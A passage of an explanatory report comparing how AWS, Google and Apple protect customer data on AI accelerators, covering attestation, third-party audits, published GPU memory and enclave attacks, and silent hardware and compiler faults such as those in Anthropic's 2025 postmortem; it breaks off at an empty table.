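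AWS says no employee has any way to reach a customer's virtual machine on a Nitro server, or data that a customer sends to an accelerator. The claim covers both Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. AWS has also put the restriction into its service terms, so a breach would violate its contract with the customer.

AWS calls this protection confidential computing and says it is "always on". The term usually means that customers can also verify the protection. But customers can't inspect a Nitro server to confirm it has no hidden login, so they have to rely on AWS's documents, the contract and an outside review by NCC Group.

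There is better evidence for the protection against other customers. In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that keeps virtual machines apart. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that, among other things, no unauthorised information flows between virtual machines. Such a proof covers the code and must assume that the processor works as its makers describe.

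AWS also encrypts the host's memory. It says this has been standard since Graviton2 and the Intel and AMD server processors of that period, so it should include Trainium3's Graviton and Xeon hosts. The statement covers the virtual machine's memory but does not mention the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights and the conversation while the model runs.

In September 2025, AWS made instance attestation generally available, including for machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025). Attestation gives customers cryptographic proof of which image a running virtual machine was built from. Before that, a customer could build a virtual machine with no remote login but could not prove to anyone else that a running machine was built that way. AWS's key service now checks the fingerprint of the machine image before it releases a key.

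In Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automated transcript of a session, two AWS employees advise customers building such an image to leave out remote-login software, install only the packages the job needs, run a firewall inside the machine and make the storage read-only. This also locks out the hospital's own staff, which is useful if the hospital wants to assure patients or a research partner that nobody there can read the combined data.

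An Nvidia GPU signs a statement about its own firmware. With Trainium, Amazon's Nitro system instead signs a statement about the virtual machine, and the speakers described the AI chip as inside that machine's protected boundary. Nitro's statement therefore covers the customer's own software but not the firmware that AWS installed on the chip.

### The encrypted flow promised for Trainium2

On April 16, 2024, AWS set out three conditions for secure AI infrastructure, according to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts*. The provider must have no access to the data, customers must be able to lock out their own staff, and any links between accelerators that an outsider could reach must be encrypted. AWS considered that Nitro already met the first condition. At the time, Nitro could meet the second only on ordinary processors. AWS planned an "end-to-end encrypted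 flow" covering Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and said both chips offered secure communication between devices.

Seventeen months later, instance attestation met much of the second condition, including on Trainium2. It is still unclear whether the third has been met, because neither the 2025 announcement nor Wilson's slides mentions encryption on the links between Trainium chips. AWS encrypts traffic on its Elastic Fabric Adapter, the network that connects separate machines. But an UltraServer joins chips in several servers by direct links, and a technician might be able to reach the cables. A customer with very sensitive data should ask AWS in writing whether those links are encrypted on the generation it plans to rent.

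The chip generation also matters for attestation. AWS's attestation depends on NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that measures the machine as it starts. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*, in the July 2026 edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists the Trainium2 machines but not the newer Trainium3 ones. Support can vary by region and may have changed since.

NitroTPM does not work on Outposts, the AWS servers that sit in customers' own buildings. If Amazon runs the Trainium systems it sells from late 2027 the way it runs Outposts, buyers will not have attestation unless Amazon adds it.

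Many businesses don't rent Trainium machines but send requests to models through Bedrock, where Amazon runs the whole stack. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a newer system for running Bedrock models that gives AWS staff no technical means of seeing customers' data. The models run in an account that belongs to Bedrock, so their developers can't see the requests either, as long as AWS keeps its word.

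### Apple's service on Google's cloud

Private Cloud Compute, the Apple service that now runs partly on Google Cloud, ran only on Apple's own chips when it started in 2024. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it uses Google servers with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors for the most demanding tasks. Apple gives no reason for using GPUs instead of TPUs.

Apple considers confidential computing insufficient on its own. It counts everything from the firmware to the application code as part of the trusted computing base, including the host's operating system, which a normal confidential virtual machine excludes. It plans to publish all of that software for inspection. If an attacker found a way around Intel's protection, for example by deducing data from the processor's timing, the software outside the virtual machine would still have to be approved by Apple and open to outside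 inspection.

Apple and Google keep a ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. Entries can be added but not removed, so nobody can secretly swap in a tampered server. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires software attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors. iPhones will send data only to software that Apple has signed, even though Google runs the data center.

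Inside each server, an isolated process is the first to read data from the network, because attackers often use malformed data to exploit programs. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys and takes no input from outside. Apple was introducing these protections gradually over the summer of 2026, so anyone assessing the service should check which are now active.

### How the designs compare

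"Blocked" in this table means that the design has a specific barrier against the party trying to read the data and that the barrier has no flaw. The TPU 8tx entries describe an announced design, and the Apple entries assume the full set of protections.

| Design | Another tenant | Rogue administrator | Physical access | Provider as a whole | State that compels the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
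| Nvidia GPU in a confidential virtual machine | Blocked | Blocked | Hard: host memory and link encrypted | Needs a flaw or a chip maker's help | Would probably have to compel a chip maker too |
| Private AI Compute on TPUs | Blocked | Blocked, unless the administrator can alter Google's internal checks | Hard, with help from building security | Not blocked | Not blocked, though past requests are gone |
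| TPU 8tx | Blocked | Blocked | Hard: host memory and links encrypted | Partly blocked: AMD guards the host, Google controls the TPU | Could order Google to change the TPU's firmware |
| Trainium2 with instance attestation | Blocked | Blocked, on AWS's word | Uncertain for links between chips | Contract forbids it, but no technical barrier outside AWS's control | Not blocked |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Blocked | Blocked | Hard, and the ledger exposes swapped hardware | Needs a flaw or another vendor's help | Would probably have to compel several companies |

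The first two columns are nearly identical, so a hospital worried only about other customers and dishonest employees has little reason to prefer a GPU to a custom chip on these grounds. The designs differ in how they protect data from the provider itself.

### Why someone has to trust the maker

There is a general argument that no custom chip can protect data from the company that both designed and runs it.

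1. A chip needs its inputs in readable form, unless it can compute on encrypted data.
2. Computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a large model.
3. So the data is readable inside the accelerator, and the accelerator's circuits and firmware control who else can get it.
4. The customer can't inspect those circuits, and the signed report about the firmware depends on a key that the maker installed or certified.
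5. So the customer has to trust the maker.
6. The maker of a rented custom chip is also its operator.

It follows that the customer has to trust the operator, which is what confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The first two premises depend on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data it can't read. In a toy version, a customer hides 5 and 7 from a server by adding the secret numbers 100 and 200, respectively, and sends 105 and 207. The server adds these and returns 312. The customer subtracts 300 and gets 12, the correct sum.

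Hiding data by adding secret numbers to it doesn't work well for multiplication. If the customer hides 5 and 7 by adding 100 and 200, the server returns 105 × 207, or 21,735, with the secret numbers mixed into the result. To remove them, the customer has to subtract 100 × 7, 200 × 5 and 100 × 200, which is more work than multiplying 5 by 7. Real schemes avoid this problem by turning each value into very large blocks of numbers and repeatedly cleaning up the errors that build up. They usually take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary processing, and often much more. An answer that takes 10 seconds on an ordinary accelerator would take about 2.8 hours at a thousandfold slowdown and more than a day at ten thousandfold. Engineers are building special chips to speed this up, so the situation could change, but the AWS speakers were right that large services still have to decrypt data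 to process it.

A published design could help most with the fourth premise. If a maker released its chip's source code and firmware, and outsiders could match both to the chip in the server, customers would need to trust the maker less. Google, Amazon and Nvidia have not done all of this.

Nvidia could in theory build a GPU that leaks data while signing a report that it is secure. But Nvidia would still have to get the data out of Google's data center, either with Google's help or by deceiving Google. Google could both build the leak into its TPUs and take the data out without another company's involvement, as could Amazon with its Trainium chips.

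Wilson, an Amazon vice president, told a conference on confidential computing that "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust". He argued that engineers should give customers good reasons for that trust, and AWS tries to do this with proofs and outside reviews. These are good reasons to believe that AWS has built what it describes, but they can't show that it won't later build something else.

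### What narrows the gap

The argument treats the provider as one actor, but most thefts by insiders involve one person. The Google engineer who copied TPU documents for almost a year was acting against his employer. Very few employees at Google or Amazon can sign accelerator firmware, and an outsider who steals an employee's login gets only that employee's access. Removing remote logins and emergency access stops nearly all of these people, even if the company as a whole could still read the data. For most customers, these people are the larger part of the risk, and Private AI Compute and Nitro, as described, both protect against them well.

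A public log of approved software fingerprints makes it harder for the provider to cheat in secret, as long as phones refuse any software whose fingerprint is not in the log. Everyone also has to see the same log, because otherwise the provider could show one version to its target and another to researchers.

A log also protects only what it records. Google's ledger covers the application programs of Private AI Compute, but Google checks the reports on the lower layers internally, so altered TPU firmware would leave no public trace. Apple's plan to publish all the software itself offers stronger protection because researchers could examine what a changed program does. No log can record a back door in a chip's circuits, although a hardware ledger would show which machines had the suspect chip.

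A host processor from an independent vendor can also help protect data from the operator. On the TPU 8tx, Google would have to get past AMD's processor to read data in the host's memory. But a TPU running harmful firmware signed by Google might still pass the identity check, and AMD's processor would then send it the data. The AMD processor protects the data only until it enters the TPU, where customers again have to trust Google as the chip's maker.

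Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust is a good test of how well a system protects customer data. The 8tx has AMD's root of trust on the host, but neither company has announced a second vendor's root of trust for the TPU itself.

Governments are the hardest party to keep away from the data, because they can force the provider to act against its own policy. Because Google's Private AI Compute discards data, Google should have none to give if a court demands last month's requests. Discarding data doesn't help if the court instead orders the provider to change the system. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on an attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to do this.

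Relying on a second vendor gives less protection against the United States government than against others. Google, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, and an American agency that could compel one of them might be able to compel two. A European hospital that fears such an order would gain more from a public log that covered the accelerator's firmware. The hospital's software would send records only to chips running firmware listed in the log, so an altered version would have to appear there first.

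## Testing security claims about hardware that outsiders cannot buy

Google and Amazon both promise that their staff cannot read customers' data on their AI chips. Researchers can test Nvidia's security claims about a GPU by buying one and trying to break its protections, but only a few selected customers can buy Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Everyone else depends on tests that the provider arranges and on whatever they can learn by renting time on the chips.

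### Who pays for the test

| Method | Who usually pays | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review by a security firm | The provider | Flaws in the parts the firm examined, and whether the design fits the claims | Parts outside the agreed scope, and later changes |
| Certification by an accredited laboratory | The provider | That one component met a published standard | Anything the standard does not ask about |
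| Formal proof | The provider | That code has a stated property for every possible input | Wrong assumptions, and properties nobody stated |
| Bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw | The provider, for each accepted flaw | That a particular flaw exists | Parts that researchers cannot reach |
| Independent attack research | Universities and their funders, sometimes with a vendor's help | That an attack works on real hardware | Hardware that researchers cannot get |
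| Open design | The maker publishes it, and readers pay for their own checking | What the design does | Whether the finished chip matches the design |

Providers pay for most of these tests, so they also choose what gets tested. The results can still be accurate. For example, Amazon's US government certificate for the encryption engine on its Nitro cards is genuine, but a customer learns nothing from it about the firmware on Trainium chips. Bounties are also hard to interpret. If nobody has claimed one for a TPU, the reason could be that TPUs are secure or that researchers don't have enough access to test them.

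### The review of Private AI Compute

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, its service for running phone users' requests on TPUs. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, all working remotely.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Cryptography of the phone's connection, and attestation and encryption between the servers | 20 |
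| The relay that hides users' internet addresses, the public ledger of approved programs, limits on outgoing connections, and the frontend server's source code | 44 |
| Writing and reviewing the public summary | 15 |

Excluding the summary, the technical work comes to 85 person-days, about four months for one person. The review did not cover the phone apps, the AMD platform that protects the service's ordinary servers, or the code of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers.

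The consultants gave the TPU much less attention than the software around it. Google claims that the TPU servers resist physical theft of data and shut out administrators and unapproved programs. The consultants included the TPU platform in the 21-day architecture review. Later they read some settings of the program that runs the model and the rules on administrators' access, which they considered appropriate. They did not check whether Google had implemented the rules as described. Their report mentions no test of the TPU's circuits, firmware or resistance to physical attack.

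NCC Group's report for Google lists 11 findings.

| Finding | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| An attacker could exhaust a program's memory by sending many messages | Medium |
| An attacker could do the same with oversized attestation data | Medium |
| Comparing the times of events could link a request to a person | Medium |
| Some functions had incorrect documentation and might behave unexpectedly | Low |
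| The phone and server did not verify a full record of how they set up their connection | Low |
| The check on a phone's certificates was fragile | Low |
| A malicious app could use up a phone's quota and lock its owner out | Low |
| Google and a relay company could together identify users | Informational |
| Stolen manufacturer certificates could let attackers overuse the service, or cause Google to reject genuine phones | Informational |
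| The service relies on keys inside phones, which a determined owner might extract | Informational |
| A tool for investigating crashes showed developers the programs' error output | Informational |

None of the findings is rated high or critical. The two memory problems threaten the service's availability, not privacy. The consultants called their overall risk low in the summary but medium in the list of findings.

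The timing problem matters more for privacy, because a single insider might be able to exploit it and would be hard to catch. If only one person used the service at a given moment, Google could match that person's login to the request that followed. Google replied that heavy traffic makes such matches difficult. NCC Group agreed that the traffic helps but still recommended stronger anonymisation.

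NCC Group also found a weakness in how auditors look up the keys that sign approved programs. An auditor joins three text fields with spaces and takes the fingerprint of the result. The fields "david", "alice bob" and "charlie" produce the same text as "david", "alice" and "bob charlie", so two different keys could share one fingerprint. NCC Group thought the practical effect was small. It also got the checking tool to display a fake identifier as valid, a fault Google says it has since fixed.

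Outside auditors also need access to Google's internal systems to check whether the service is running the approved programs, so Google decides who can audit it. Even NCC Group could not verify everything independently. Its consultants lacked permission to look at crash data, so a Google employee shared a screen, crashed the programs and showed that no copy of their memory appeared. The consultants also only skimmed a list of more than 370 internal services that the programs could contact, and some of the links to the services' descriptions were broken.

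NCC Group concluded that users' data could reach outsiders only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for example, have its own central controller authorise a changed frontend server that copied every request. A single dishonest employee couldn't do this, because different teams' procedures protect the controller, the key store and the TPU hardware. The code and design reviews support NCC Group's conclusion well for the servers and the connections between them, but for the TPU it depends much more on Google's own account.

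NCC Group's consultants considered whether Google could have done better. One option is to split each request among several independent companies so that none of them sees the real data. Current methods can do this for small jobs, such as producing a digital signature, but running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. The consultants knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out.

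### Amazon's review and its proof

NCC Group had earlier reviewed Nitro, the system that runs AWS's servers. Anthony Liguori, an Amazon vice president, summarises the result in *Amazon Web Services Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute*. The reviewers examined seven claims:

- AWS employees cannot log in to the servers.
- No administrative command can reach customers' content on a server.
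- Employees cannot read customers' content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network storage.
- Employees cannot read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every use of these commands.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, which employees cannot install directly.

The reviewers judged whether the system, as AWS designed it, could meet these claims, and "found no gaps" that would undermine them "as a matter of design". That is useful because a bad design would fail on every server, but a good design does not prove that each server follows it. None of the seven claims mentions an accelerator.

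Amazon has gone further with its proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. A proof can cover more cases than testing can. Suppose a program accepts ten different commands and must never give two customers the same piece of memory. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 commands, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years. A mathematician can instead prove that memory starts out correctly divided and that each command keeps it that way, which takes eleven arguments and covers sequences of any length.

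Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four properties that Amazon has proved:

- Nobody without authorisation can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified command does exactly what its specification describes.
- The code never fails with a runtime error.
- The code never reads or writes memory outside the areas it should use.

The proofs cover the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and Amazon plans to extend them to the rest of the engine's main components. Amazon's description of Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor overstates what has been proved, because the proofs cover only part of one component.

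The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and that the Rust compiler translates the engine's code faithfully. Neither is certain, and several well-known attacks on cloud servers have exploited processor flaws.

The engine is available only on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Saidi does not mention Trainium, and the announcement does not cover any Trainium3 machine with an Intel host. Even where the engine is available, the proofs concern one customer's access to another's virtual machine, not the accelerator's memory or firmware, and they would not apply if Amazon loaded different code. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would let them check whether the stated properties are the right ones.

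### Attacks on GPUs that researchers could buy

Outside research on GPUs has moved quickly because anyone can get one. One example is research on *Rowhammer*, a weakness in computer memory. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row until some bits flip. A program can then change data it has no permission to touch.

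Researchers had known for more than a decade about Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing a computer's memory flips nearby bits, before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on a GPU. The paper reported eight flipped bits on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card and none on two other GPUs. It also showed that flipped bits could make AI models less accurate.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) showed that flipped bits could do far more damage. An ordinary program on an A6000 gained access to all the GPU's memory, read another user's cryptographic keys, and then took over the whole computer. This worked with the card's error correction turned off, which was the default at two cloud companies the researchers checked. Turning it on can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

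Nvidia had recommended error correction as the main defence. It repairs one wrong bit in each group of 128 and detects two, but can miss three. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested that defence with a much stronger attack on four models of Nvidia card. They flipped about 189,000 bits in the areas they tested. Only 387 groups had two flipped bits and two groups had three, so error correction would have repaired almost everything. But on an A6000 with error correction on, the remaining errors were enough to cause a crash about once an hour and to let the researchers take control of the computer.

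The same team told Nvidia about the GPUThor attack in April 2026, and Nvidia asked it to keep the attack confidential until August 25. Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21, and the researchers planned to release the attack code on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The flaw has no CVE number because Rowhammer affects memory in general, not just Nvidia's products, according to OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty for the earlier GPUBreach attack.

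These results do not show that TPUs or Trainium chips have the same weakness. The vulnerable cards use GDDR6 graphics memory, whereas the custom chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory. The Nvidia A100 also uses high-bandwidth memory, and *GPUHammer* found no flipped bits on it. But Nvidia's own notice lists its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its main AI server chips, as possibly affected. Someone with a TPU in a laboratory could test whether it is vulnerable.

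### Attacks on confidential computing

Buying the hardware also lets researchers act as a dishonest cloud operator, because the owner of a machine controls everything outside the protected area. This matters for testing confidential computing.

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University studied confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). They tried to read about 4.2 million locations through which the host can normally control the GPU. The share that returned data fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. Nvidia does not document what all of these do.

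They also intercepted messages between the host and the GPU. The GPU's firmware and the driver encrypted the contents of commands but left some metadata readable, such as the position of the next message in the queue. An operator could use this to follow the GPU's activity and perhaps to interfere with the order of commands. The researchers did not recover any customer data, but they could not fully examine the path that carries it because that part of Nvidia's software is closed. They reported all their findings to Nvidia. Outsiders can therefore inspect only part of even a GPU that anyone can buy, but they could not have run any of these tests on a TPU.

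A more serious attack, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025. Researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. According to SC Media, they built it from cheap, widely available electronics and used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protected environments. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation report. The attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which rely on those environments, according to SecurityWeek.

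Intel (2025) replied that its protection already excluded physical attacks of this kind, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that trusted execution environments are supposed to separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Their position is not reasonable, because the company that runs the chip can open the server whenever it likes.

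This also affects custom chips. Private AI Compute depends on AMD's environments for its ordinary servers, the part that NCC Group left out, and the planned TPU 8tx depends on an AMD host. The hardware would not stop Google from attaching such a device in its own data centres, although doing so would take a change of policy or a group of cooperating staff.

### What researchers can do by renting

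Researchers can still attack a cloud by renting machines in it, especially if the provider agrees. VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, used a variant of an Intel processor flaw from 2018 to attack virtual machines on Google Cloud and AWS. Both companies gave permission and free access. VUSec says it could extract secrets within hours and that neither company noticed the attacks, which ran for weeks.

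On AWS, unlike on Google's cloud, the researchers reached only non-sensitive data belonging to the host. Google paid them more than $150,000, the largest bounty its cloud programme had ever awarded, and Amazon paid for part of the research, according to CyberScoop. Both companies have patched the flaw. Independent researchers can therefore test a provider rigorously even with that provider's support. This research could also build on years of public work on Intel's processors.

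Outsiders with less support can verify less. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the security firm Trail of Bits examined Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas that AWS customers can create within their virtual machines. The firm had to assume that Amazon's hypervisor is trustworthy, because everything else depends on it. Amazon also says that different customers' machines never share a particular part of the processor's memory at the same time, which would prevent one kind of spying. Trail of Bits found little further information to check this claim against.

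No researcher has published a comparable attack on a data-centre TPU or a Trainium chip. The published TPU attacks concern Edge TPUs, small versions that go into devices and that anyone can buy. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about protecting Edge TPUs from side channels, which are physical signs such as power use that can reveal what a chip is doing. It builds on TPUXtract, an earlier method for working out the structure of a secret AI model running on such a chip. The two TPU flaws that CertiK published, which Google announced with CVE numbers, were also in the Edge TPU. Researchers seem to find problems in TPUs when they can get hold of them, so the lack of published attacks on the larger ones is weak evidence that they are safe.

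### Does secrecy help?

Attackers have to understand a chip before they can attack it. The GPUThor researchers had to work out undocumented details of Nvidia's memory system by experimenting on real cards. Once researchers publish their code, as the GPUBreach team did, less skilled attackers can use it against anyone who has not installed the defences. Someone planning an attack on a TPU would have to experiment on machines that Google watches. Google could therefore detect the work, although VUSec went undetected for weeks, which suggests that providers can't count on detection.

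Secrecy keeps out honest researchers more reliably than it keeps out spies, because a foreign intelligence service can ask a Google employee for confidential documents and a university can't. Anyone who obtained the TPU documents that Linwei Ding copied would know more than the researchers who might have warned the public. If the TPU meets Google's own standard of staying secure when its design is known, publishing more of that design would do little to weaken its security, though it might still help competitors.

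Repeated testing can greatly change the estimate of a risk, as work on Nvidia's memory shows. *GPUHammer* found an average of two flipped bits in each memory bank tested on the A6000. Fourteen months later, *GPUThor* found more than 14,000 per bank on the same model. After the first test alone, error correction would have seemed sufficient. A commissioned review is usually a single test by a small team, so it can easily stop too early.

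Counting published flaws is a poor way to compare chips that outsiders can buy with chips they cannot. A single AWS advisory, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-289* (2026), lists several flaws in Nvidia's driver, while AWS has announced only about two in the Trainium driver over several years. But Nvidia's driver is larger, and many more people examine it.

Keeping a chip's design secret helps protect customers from criminals and other tenants, at least until someone learns how the chip works. This advantage will shrink as Google and Amazon sell their chips for use in other companies' buildings, where more people can examine them. Secrecy doesn't protect customers from the provider, which already has the designs, and customers lose the independent researchers who might have found problems.

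### Firmware reviews as a middle course

A company can let outsiders check its firmware without publishing the code. The Open Compute Project, the industry group for data-centre hardware, started a programme for this in 2023 called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A device maker hires a security firm from an approved list and gives it the source code. The firm reports flaws to the maker, which can then fix them. The security firm then signs and publishes a short report with the scope of the review, any remaining flaws and the fingerprint of the firmware it examined.

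A review that includes the firmware's fingerprint is more useful than an ordinary review because customers can check whether it covers the firmware they are using. If a firm reviews version 7.1 of an accelerator's firmware and the maker later installs version 7.2, a customer whose attestation report contains the fingerprint of 7.2 can see that the review does not cover it. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute does not let customers make this check for the TPU's firmware.

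Under S.A.F.E., the maker still chooses and pays the reviewer, although the approved list and published scope make it harder to hide a superficial review. Customers also have to trust the reviewer, because they can't see the code. The fingerprint helps only if the chip can report its own firmware to the customer. Trainium customers can't currently use the fingerprint this way, because Amazon's attestation covers the virtual machine but not the firmware that AWS installs on the chip.

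Cloud providers can press their suppliers to take part in S.A.F.E. reviews by refusing to buy unreviewed devices. That pressure disappears when a provider makes chips for its own use, and neither Google nor Amazon has announced a S.A.F.E. review of its accelerator firmware. The pressure could return when they sell chips to others. Oracle expects to house Google's TPUs from 2027, and it could make a published review of each firmware version a condition of the contract.

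## Checking that the chip computes the right answer

A customer can use a reviewed design and a signed report to check which code a chip runs, but not whether the chip calculates correctly. Faulty silicon, compilers, libraries or configurations can all cause wrong answers. The model may still produce fluent text, so people tend to notice the errors late and blame something else.

### What each fault looks like in a model's answers

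Faulty silicon can cause *silent data corruption*, a wrong result that raises no error. The fault is usually in one chip and appears only occasionally. A customer whose request runs on that chip may get a made-up detail or an argument that goes wrong halfway. tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) points out that such answers look just like a model's ordinary mistakes. The problem usually disappears when the request is sent to another chip.

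A compiler fault affects every chip that runs the same compiled program, so another chip of the same type produces the same error. The error may appear only when a server processes a particular number of requests together. The same model weights work normally on a different type of chip.

In a configuration fault, the chip and the compiler both work correctly, but someone has switched on a wrong setting or sent requests to the wrong servers. The errors start on the day of a change, so the provider's record of changes is the best place to look for the cause.

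Customers can't see that record, and if the compiler is closed, they also can't see how it turned their program into chip instructions. They can show that an operation gives a wrong result and stop using it, but they need the provider, which also made the faulty product, to explain the cause, say which other programs it affects and supply a fix.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In early August 2025, users began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, two in configuration and one in a compiler.

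| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | About 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 start going to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| August 25 | Anthropic installs a wrong setting on its TPU servers |
| August 25–26 | New code for choosing words sets off a hidden bug in the TPU compiler |
| August 29 | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads its traffic sends many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
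| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the TPU setting |
| September 4 | Anthropic corrects the routing and withdraws the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic withdraws the code from Claude Opus 3 |
| September 18 | The routing fix finishes reaching Amazon's Bedrock, the last platform |

Misrouting affected some users much more than the averages suggest, because once a request went to a wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted in that period. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

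The wrong TPU setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests this fault or the compiler fault affected, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

The compiler fault had a longer history. Claude picks each token by calculating a probability for every candidate, discarding the least likely ones and drawing at random from the rest. On TPUs, this means sorting probabilities spread over tens of chips. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token. Claude computed the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but XLA, the TPU compiler, had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed.

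If two tokens have probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3000, both round to 0.3008 in bf16. They then tie in a bf16 step, but the first ranks higher in a 32-bit step. When steps disagreed in this way, the most probable token could drop off the list, so Anthropic added a workaround.

In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse bug. The code used *approximate top-k*, a fast way to find the most probable tokens that is supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. It returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and models. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k operation, and on whether debugging tools were on.

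Anthropic's engineers reduced the bug to a short program that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. They gave the program to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm and worked with them on a fix. Meanwhile, they switched Claude to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. A customer without its own low-level code would have had to wait for the compiler team.

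Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy. For example, if a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance typically moves its score by about 1.3 points, while a fault that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the score by at most 0.64 points. Engineers would need more than 15,000 questions for a drop of that size to be twice the typical random variation.

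Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong. Restricting staff access to customers' data makes this kind of fault harder to find.

Anthropic's public account also changed as it learned more. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the company's September 9 notice, which listed Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests under the second fault. Three days later the company added Opus 3, and its engineers were ultimately unable to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since built evaluations that better distinguish working versions of a model from broken ones, and planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also checks new releases for unexpected characters and has moved some operations to 32 bits.

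### How often chips miscalculate

None of Anthropic's three faults came from a defective chip. Defective chips are a bigger worry in training, where thousands of accelerators exchange results at every step and one wrong number can spread to all of them.

Google's Gemini team expected silent corruption to affect its training on TPUs every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023). Figures from GPU clusters are similar. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's experience with 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is also about one every eight days.

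None of these figures is for Trainium, and their close agreement is partly luck, because each company counts differently and can count only what it detects. ByteDance's rate also fell during the study, from 13 incidents in the first half to 5 in the second, as engineers removed the bad chips.

Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, and training continued through the rest. Meta (2025) warns that corrupted *gradients*, the numbers used to adjust a model's weights, can make training appear to progress for weeks or months when it isn't.

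Even when a chip fault has visible effects, it is easy to mistake for a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs from the same starting point on the same machines. In six of them the *loss*, the measure of a model's error during training, shot up, each time at a different step. Other runs went normally. A software bug would usually strike at the same step, so the engineers suspected a chip and eventually confirmed it was at fault. More often, according to the paper, engineers first spend days or weeks looking for a software bug.

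In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits at different points in small language models during training. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation caused a big jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words to attend to, hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training.

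### The chance of a faulty chip in a pod

Google's coming TPU 8t will connect up to 9,600 chips in one pod. If each chip has a chance p of being faulty, it is sound with probability 1 − p, and the whole pod is sound with probability (1 − p)^9600. So the chance of at least one faulty chip is

1 − (1 − p)^9600

For p = 1 in 10,000, (0.9999)^9600 is about 0.38, which leaves a 62% chance that something in the pod is faulty.

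| Assumed p | Faulty chips expected in a pod | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
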